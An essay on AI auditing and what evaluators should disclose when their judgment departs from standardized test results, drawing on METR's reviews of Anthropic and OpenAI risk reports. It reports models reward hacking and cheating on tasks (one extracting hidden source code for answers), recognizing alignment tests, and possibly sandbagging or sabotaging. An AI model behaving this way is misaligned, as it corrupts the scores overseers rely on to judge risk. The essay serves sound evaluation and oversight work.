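# What AI auditors should disclose when their judgment departs from standardized evaluations

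## Auditors, safety cases and standardized evaluations

In its February 2026 Risk Report, the AI company Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, automating research and development was very low. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone.

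METR reached the same conclusion in a different way, by weighing, among other things, its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anyone who relies on METR's conclusion also relies on how it weighed that evidence. The same is true when any expert examines an AI system and judges it more or less dangerous than its results on standard tests suggest. What should that expert have to disclose, to whom, and with what proof that the judgment is reliable?

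### Who audits AI systems, and what they produce

An auditor, in the broad sense, is a person or body outside the development team that examines an AI system or its developer and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for work with deep access to non-public information. Many people who do such work call themselves evaluators or assessors, and the broad sense includes them too.

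Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR measures what models can do on their own, and Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Governments also test models, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues note that these bodies' tests before release have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Commercial firms are now entering the field with far more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business would test Anthropic's models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

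An auditor's simplest product is a test report. The auditor runs tests on a model, often before release, and writes up the results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups tested GPT-5 on long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

A review starts from the developer's own analysis instead. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this a confirmatory assessment, because the outsider examines how the developer reached its conclusions rather than applying independent methods. Sometimes a review is the only practical option. When OpenAI studied how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm, the experiments needed infrastructure that few outsiders have, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize its methods and results. It then recorded which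 recommendations it had adopted and why it had refused the others. Reviewers' access to information varies a good deal. For a review in October 2025, METR had internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report.

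The newest kind of audit takes place inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. "Embedded" covers a range of arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests, and says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

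There is no common standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, as Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" that would at least show readers how much an audit relies on the developer's claims. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level.

All these products involve two jobs, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes in its glossary. An evaluation is a particular test or measurement. An assessment is a broader judgment about whether evidence from tests, documents, interviews and other sources supports a conclusion about risk. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that generating evidence and analysing it are so different that there is little gain in one project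 doing both. Whether or not one project should do both, a reader needs to know whether a given sentence in an audit comes from an evaluation or an assessment.

### How a standardized evaluation works

A standardized evaluation tests an AI system using a fixed, written procedure and a fixed scoring rule, so that others can repeat the test and compare results.

A standardized evaluation begins with a set of tasks. METR's time-horizon measure, for instance, uses a shared collection of tasks and expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed with a stated reliability. A horizon of two hours at 50% reliability means that the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The tasks should be private or newly written where possible, because a model that saw the answers in its training data, or can look them up during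 the test, will get a score that overstates its ability.

Next the evaluator has to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Current models work through a "harness", the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the chance to retry, and within a budget. Both the harness and the budget affect the result. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. A fixed harness is suitable for comparing two models, but it may lack a feature that would have let one of them finish the task.

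A scoring rule then turns the record of the test into a number, but people still have to judge which successes are genuine. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. METR's human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

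The final step is to compare the results with a threshold and make a decision. The developer sets the threshold in advance, as the level of a capability that would call for stronger safeguards or for holding a model back. For gpt-oss, the question was whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" in biology or hacking. The comparison is difficult because the threshold describes what people could do in the world, while a score describes performance on tasks. For example, a model with a low success rate may still be useful to an attacker. If it succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, at $20 an attempt, and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average and pays about $400 for a success. This is why OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost of a success. People can also reasonably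 disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed its early-warning threshold.

### What a safety case is, and what its reviewer checks

A single test score is seldom enough to show that a system is safe, so developers use test results as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power and on the railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. A safety case includes a claim about what is safe and under what conditions, evidence such as test scores, surveys, incident records and descriptions of safeguards, and the reasoning meant to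 connect the evidence to the claim.

The risk reports that AI developers publish are often looser than this but have the same structure. Anthropic's February report claimed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. The argument had to justify a large inference from survey answers to a conclusion about catastrophic risk.

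A safety-case reviewer is an auditor who judges whether a safety case or risk report supports its conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists accuracy, completeness and soundness of reasoning as the things to check, and METR found problems with the February report in all three areas. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It had also not considered that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk.

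These faults are of different kinds. Anyone with the data can confirm the miscount. The case that the survey is weak rests on statistics and on the earlier research METR cited about how people answer such questions. Someone found the missing scenario by imagining how events could unfold, and no checklist would reliably have produced it. Most reviews contain a mix of these kinds, so the reader's grounds for trusting the reviewer differ from one finding to the next.

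A reviewer also has to say whether the safety case supports the claim and whether the claim is true. METR concluded that the case did not support the claim, but that the claim was true. If it had published only one of these conclusions, readers would have been badly wrong about the other.

### Why auditors need both tests and judgment

The case for standardized tests rests largely on trust. Another team can rerun them to check the results. When METR expanded its task collection and changed the underlying software, it reported the change and retested models so that readers could distinguish progress in the models from the effects of the new test setup. Rules fixed in advance also leave less room for the result to be influenced by a developer's wish to release a product or an auditor's wish to be invited back. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but payment never depends on the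 result, and some assessors decline it.

Working inside a company also puts social pressure on auditors. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article by Krywko, reports a worry from Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He fears that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will soon be judging their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Standardization protects against this only in part. Friendship cannot change a score that a script computes, but it can affect which tests the auditor chooses and how hard the auditor pushes the model.

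However, tests have some gaps that more tests of the same kind will not fill. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Some of the most serious risks may also arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders get the finished version. Benchmarks don't cover these things, but an auditor can learn about them by interviewing staff and reading incident records.

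Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in the test unrepresentative. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. A model inclined to protect itself would underperform, but GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a further task. Apollo then read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it recognized an alignment test in 52% of the samples, against 0% in the comparison samples. This presumably makes the scores somewhat less reassuring, but somebody has to judge by how much, because there is no formula for it. Such cases may well become more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the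 abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Judgment can take all of this into account, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check. Two able people can read the same records and reach different conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it.

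### What a duty to disclose would address

One danger is that an auditor passes off an unfounded opinion as expertise. Whether the opinion is alarming or reassuring, the auditor's title and privileged access lead people to give it more weight than its grounds justify. Courts have long dealt with this problem in expert witnesses. Two American reviews of forensic science, in 2009 and 2016, found examiners claiming a certainty that no adequate study of their error rates supported.

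The opposite danger is that a developer or regulator dismisses a sound warning because no score supports it. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but companies' public record of responding to warnings in general is not encouraging. Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 had drawn no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without disclosing it, so 154 is an upper limit on the number they neglected. Still, these were empirical findings, and companies are unlikely to respond better to a warning that rests on an auditor's reading of ambiguous evidence.

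Requiring auditors to give written reasons helps with both dangers. If auditors have to state which evidence changed their conclusion, and what is known about how often such judgments turn out right, readers can more easily spot an unsupported opinion. A developer who rejects a reasoned warning also has to say which of the reasons is wrong. NTIA, a US government agency, made a related point in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), which held that where no consensus standards exist, readers cannot understand, compare or believe audits unless auditors disclose their scope and method.

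A duty to disclose their judgments leaves auditors free to reach any conclusion. A regulator could instead forbid them to go beyond the evaluation scores, but that would block sound warnings about problems the tests missed as well as unfounded opinions. A disclosure duty also doesn't decide whose view prevails, since a developer may read the auditor's reasons in full and release the model anyway.

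The duty can discourage auditors from disagreeing with test results. If disagreeing takes a week of writing and agreeing takes a line, some auditors will agree. Liability can have the same effect. One commenter told NTIA that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no inquiry. A heavy duty is most likely to silence auditors whose worries are real but hard to prove, and theirs are the reasons the public most needs to read.

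## When a reviewer's conclusion counts as a departure

An auditor departs from a standardized evaluation when their conclusion, or their confidence in it, differs from what follows from the results under a reading rule. A reading rule is an agreement, made before the test, about what each possible result would mean. Without one, a developer and an auditor can look at the same score and each believe the other is overriding it.

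### The reading rule

METR's test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the rule for scoring cheating. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so a reader can treat 11 hours as the official result and ask anyone who prefers another number to explain why. Without a standard method, an auditor could have picked any of the three and presented it as the result of the test.

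Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had no such rule. In its report on sabotage risk, Anthropic claimed that these tests had produced no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would indicate such goals. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. If Anthropic had written beforehand that, for example, one deceptive act in 10,000 tasks would count against its claim, anyone could have checked whether the misbehaviour met that threshold. Without one, METR could not tell whether it counted, and could only report its impression that there might be more such behaviour to find.

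A minimal rule would be easy to write. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, set out a much fuller rule, which they call a claim contract. In their tool, one model plays the user and questions the model under test, and another model grades the conversation. A score holds only for a fixed set of scenarios, grading instructions, questioner, grader, settings and number of reruns. This strictness is justified because, although the model under test had the largest influence on the scores, the choice of questioner and grader also mattered a lot. The smallest grader passed 44% of the failures that the strongest one rated as severe. Under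 the contract, a score can support the claim that one model did better than another on these scenarios, but not any claim that a model is safe to deploy. An auditor who accepts a good score from this tool and still calls the system unsafe to deploy is therefore not departing from the evaluation.

The rule has to cover the analysis as well as the test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculations and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a rule about the pace of progress would be more robust than a rule about one model's level. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3 minutes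 to 30 is much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that called for a review after every tenfold increase would treat these increases as equal.

Auditors and developers often leave such things unstated. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and checked, among other things, whether they stated their assumptions, including what counts as good performance. Twelve reports stated some, and none did so comprehensively. An auditor who finds no rule can still write one after the fact and say so, but this is weaker because someone who already knows the result can choose a rule under which nothing counts as a departure.

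### Four kinds of departure

A reviewer can also depart from a standardized evaluation by treating its result as uninformative, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR declined to treat any of its three estimates as robust, including the one from its standard method. It used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader choice of the same kind. When METR assessed whether AI companies' internal agents would attempt harmful actions, it put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave. Setting a test aside, even if it looks like mere caution, leaves the conclusion resting entirely on whatever the auditor uses instead.

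**Drawing the opposite conclusion.** The nearest public example concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the company's policy, Anthropic meets a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR's reviewers said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report, judged that Anthropic did seem to have crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

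A reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the company but with different confidence has still departed from it. In the 2025 pilot review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but it was slightly less confident because it thought Opus 4 might be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR also agreed with Anthropic on Opus 4.6, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Readers easily miss this kind of departure because the overall conclusion is the same. It matters most for the next model, which will not yet have been in public use when the company decides whether to release it.

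A reviewer can **accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it**, as METR did with Anthropic's February case on automated research. Such a review may look like an endorsement, but the developer can't reuse the argument. If Anthropic made the same case for a stronger model, METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 would not support it.

### Grounds for distrusting a score

An auditor who departs from a score usually has a technical reason for distrusting it. Five such reasons are common, and they differ in whether they suggest the score is too high or too low.

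A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the top models on Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, are 1 percentage point apart, while the standard error of a difference is about 3.4 points. METR's time horizon measurements reached a similar limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added much longer tasks. A saturated test can't rule out a dangerous ability, so a developer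 may turn to weaker evidence such as a staff survey. But saturation doesn't show that the ability exists, so an auditor who concludes that it does needs other evidence.

Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction, since a model that spots a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The study measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, so an auditor who cites evaluation awareness as a reason to depart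 from a test result also needs evidence that the model acted on it.

The same experiment measured weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability. Earlier researchers had used the same questions for every model, and some that worked well on one model did little better than chance on another. This fixed set understated awareness by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen separately for each model. The best and worst of the 12 models were only 0.13 apart, so a shortfall of that size could change their ranking. An auditor can often test for weak elicitation by trying harder to draw out the ability, though a better score may not change the conclusion. METR thought it plausible that Opus 4 could reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive support software, such as a system that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, but did not see this as strong evidence of sabotage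 risk, partly because such a system would be so impractical.

*EvalSafetyGap* cites surveys that warn of the opposite error, a score inflated because the model was trained on test data. Outsiders rarely see the training data, so this inflation is hard to measure. It is easier to measure when answers leak during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate rose from 11 hours to more than 270 when METR gave credit for cheating, some of which involved finding hidden answers or details of the hidden scoring tests. Not all of the increase comes from leaked answers, but it gives an idea of how much a score can be inflated.

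Finally, a test may not measure the harm people care about. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's easily checked ones. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A high score on software tasks may therefore overstate how close a model is to automating research. Tests can also understate risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they miss risks from new uses and unfamiliar tasks. The best remedy is to measure the harm more directly, as researchers did for biology by putting novices in a real laboratory.

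### Stating the size of a departure

METR grades its disagreements as minor, significant or critical, depending on whether they are likely to change a report's key conclusion. The grades help a developer decide what to fix first, but readers can't tell from them whether slightly reduced confidence means a risk of 2% or 10% instead of 1%. Reporting a likelihood ratio would make this clear.

Suppose that, under the reading rule, the results imply a 5% risk that a system is dangerous, and the reviewer says 30%. The first step is to turn both figures into odds, by dividing the chance that the system is dangerous by the chance that it is not:

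- Results: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- Reviewer: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429
- Size of the departure: 0.429 / 0.053 = about 8.1

The reviewer has raised the odds about 8.1-fold, and the next step is to work out how much of this increase the cited evidence explains. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. Suppose the reviewer found an incident in which the model got around a safeguard. If 40% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones would produce such an incident, its likelihood ratio is 2. A second finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they explain a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which raises the risk from 5% to about 14%. The remaining factor of about 2.7 (8.1 / 3), which raises the risk from 14% to 30%, is unexplained judgment.

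The unexplained part may still be right, since an experienced auditor may have noticed something that is hard to put into words. But the reader can't check that part against the evidence, and has to judge it by how often this auditor has been right before.

Odds are more useful here than percentage points because the most serious risks are often small. A move from 0.1% to 0.8% raises the odds about eightfold, but it is less than one percentage point and would be easy to dismiss as rounding.

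The calculation also shows departures that the headline would hide. Suppose a good test result had cut the odds to a quarter. A reviewer who considers that result uninformative would multiply the odds by 4 to reverse the cut, raising a 5% risk to about 17%. When a reviewer rejects a developer's argument but accepts its conclusion, two large factors may cancel out. The reviewer should then report both, because an overall factor of 1 looks the same as no disagreement.

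The method has many limits. Its factors are estimates, and small changes in them matter. If the incident could support a factor anywhere from 1 to 4, and the second finding anywhere from 1 to 2, the evidence explains a rise of between 1-fold and 8-fold. The unexplained factor could then be anywhere from the full 8.1 down to about 1, which would leave almost nothing unexplained. The 5% is also uncertain, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out how often a given score precedes one.

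Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one already takes the other evidence into account. If the second finding repeats the first in another form, the two together support a factor of 2, and the unexplained part grows to about 4.1. Two findings can also together support a larger factor than the product of their separate ones, when each has an innocent explanation but the explanations can't both be true.

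A single piece of evidence often moves a reviewer's estimates in different directions. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete harmful side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

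A reviewer can also work backwards from 30% and choose factors that multiply to 8.1. Writing down the factors before settling on a final figure would make this harder, though only the reviewer would know whether they did it in that order. The numbers are best used to find where people disagree. For example, a developer can argue that the incident supports a factor of 1.1 instead of 2.

### Should reassurance carry a heavier duty?

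The same 8.1-fold departure can also be downward, from 30% to 5%. One could ask for the same disclosure in both cases, because an unsupported opinion is equally unsupported in either direction. The argument for asking reviewers to disclose more when they lower the estimate is that missing a real danger does more harm than raising a false alarm.

A calculation shows when the second view is right. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of 19 and holding back a safe one causes a loss of 1. A company that wants to minimize the expected loss should hold a system back when the risk is above 5%, the point where the two expected losses are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). Now suppose the results imply a risk of 30%, the reviewer says 3%, and the company releases the system. If the results were right, the expected loss is 0.30 × 19 = 5.7, against 0.7 for holding back, so the reviewer's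 mistake added 5.0. If instead the results imply 3%, the reviewer says 30%, and the company holds back, the expected loss is 0.97 rather than 0.57, assuming the results were right. That mistake added only 0.4, less than a twelfth of the loss added by mistaken reassurance.

A small mistaken departure does the same harm in either direction. Moving the estimate from 6% to 4% by mistake raises the expected loss by 0.2, and so does moving it from 4% to 6%. The low threshold already accounts for the greater harm of a missed danger, so wrong reassurance does more damage only because the risk can be much further above 5% than below it.

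The answer also depends on treating a missed danger as 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the ratio is only 3, the threshold rises to 25%. Mistaken reassurance from 30% to 3% then adds 0.2 to the expected harm and the mirror-image false alarm adds 0.88, so alarms would need the more thorough check. A ratio of 3 seems far too low for a possible catastrophe. But some harms of false alarms are easy to overlook. They can delay useful systems, and they give developers a reason to take the next warning less seriously. The Belfer Center's review found that companies already leave most serious findings without a documented response, so auditors have little credibility to lose. However, a company can end an unnecessary delay, but it can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The argument for checking reassurance more thoroughly is therefore strong when the decision is whether to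 release a model's weights.

With two duties, auditors and developers would have a reason to choose the label that requires less paperwork. Near a threshold, they could do this with a small change of wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that when Anthropic said its research speed-up was not yet twofold, METR calculated from one of the company's own indicators that it was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Similarly, an auditor who had to write ten pages for a reassuring departure but one page for an inconclusive result could call the result inconclusive and give the reassurance in conversation.

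Sometimes the direction of the departure isn't clear. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol is reassuring compared with the 270-hour reading, but it hardly departs from the 11-hour one. METR's review of Anthropic's July models was reassuring about catastrophic risk but alarming about the early-warning threshold.

It would be better to require the same written reasons for each claim, whether the reviewer's conclusion is more or less reassuring than the evaluation result. The amount of checking should depend on how large the departure is and how serious the consequences would be if the reviewer were wrong. Where the main worry is missing a catastrophe, reassuring conclusions will usually be checked more closely. Auditors would gain little by calling a departure something else, because a move from 30% to 5% is the same size under any name.

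## How AI reviewers have reported disagreements since 2025

Most of the detailed public disagreements between a reviewer and a developer come from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The most detailed is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which covers Anthropic's February report. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument, so it had to give reasons for both judgments.

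### The survey behind Anthropic's February report

Anthropic set out to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development in any field. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, which would normally supply the evidence, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software and tools. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

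Five of the 16 participants initially gave other answers. After contacting them, Anthropic wrote that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

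The answer options weakened the argument more than the miscount did. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same one. If all 16 had thought it was 40%, the result would have been unanimous, but Anthropic would have had no grounds for calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

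METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter requirements. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could answer such a question well. Its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work, and it was even more sceptical of their guesses about the most that anyone could do with a model they had hardly used.

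Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR called this a minor issue because the summaries it received of those conversations showed no sign of strong pressure. A harsher grade would have been defensible, since five respondents, nearly a third of the total, had first chosen something other than the lowest answer, and four of them switched to it after hearing from the company. Anyone who had misread the question in a way that understated the risk was not contacted, so their answer stayed the same.

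The small sample was another minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had said no, the share of staff who would say yes could still have been as high as 17%. At that share, 16 randomly chosen staff would all say no about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps. First, Anthropic had missed the scenario in which AI greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR's example was AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results while people only choose the direction of research. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several sciences.

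### Claims, grades and versions

METR divided Anthropic's case into five claims. For each one it judged the reasoning, the information provided and whether METR itself agreed. The updated version of the review gives these verdicts:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
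| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If confidence in the model's limits falls, risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

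The table shows exactly where METR diverged from Anthropic's argument. METR accepted that the model could not fully automate research but was unsure that this made the risk low. It still agreed, for other reasons, that the risk was very low.

On METR's severity scale, a significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's key conclusion. A critical issue would probably change that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the February report.

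METR's grades are a bit misleading because METR graded each flaw after taking its own outside evidence into account. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. So a grade depends partly on what else the reviewer knows. The same survey could deserve a worse grade if it were used to argue that a brand-new model was safe. A developer who wants to reuse an argument needs to know how badly it fails without outside evidence, and the scale doesn't measure this.

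METR named its outside evidence. It cited early results on a test called MirrorCode and general impressions formed while the model was in public use, in addition to its own time-horizon tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated any risky field of science.

How much the lack of reports should count depends on how likely such a success was to become public. If the chance was 90%, silence cuts the odds that the model could do it to about a tenth of what they were. If companies or governments would have kept half of such successes secret, silence only halves the odds. METR didn't say which of these was closer to its view or put a number on "very low", so it is hard to tell how much it disagreed with Anthropic's evidence.

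METR also had private evidence from Anthropic: an analysis of how staff used the model, results from a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR reported that this material made the risk look lower, but not by enough to replace the outside evidence. Readers can't check the material, but they know how it affected METR's judgment and that METR's agreement didn't rest on it alone.

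METR also agreed with more than it had investigated. Anthropic's claim covered every field, but METR had not looked deeply into whether AI research is a good early sign for other fields, because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and computer security. It had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons either. For those fields, its agreement seems to rest largely on the lack of public reports. METR stated these limits, so readers can tell that its agreement is better supported for software than for biology.

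METR wrote two versions of the review. The original covers the report as it stood on April 27, 2026, while the updated version assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version drops a significant issue about the miscounted answer and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. METR recommended that readers use the original, which was sensible because someone who saw only the updated verdicts would see the information rated "sufficient" and might not realize that the company had misreported its main piece of evidence.

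An appendix lists the removed issues and the dates of the exchange. METR began the official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and finished both versions on April 27. Anthropic therefore had about a month to respond to the objections before METR finalized its text. According to the appendix, Anthropic made no redactions but could have vetoed publication.

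### When the model may recognize the test

METR had used most of this format in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people using it. Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, a trial audit of the model's alignment and observations of the model in use. METR gave verdicts on Anthropic's overall conclusions, on nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster and on three general claims about the model. It fully agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the general claims, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

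Anthropic and METR disagreed about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic argued that sandbagging on general capability tests would rarely help a misaligned model, because a model that looked weak would get fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that the model might sandbag to mislead researchers about long-term trends, or to wait for a better opportunity. Test scores could not have settled this disagreement, because it was about whether to believe them.

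An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. These totals understate how much Anthropic fixed, because METR added some new issues and Anthropic resolved others in conversation. METR also had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

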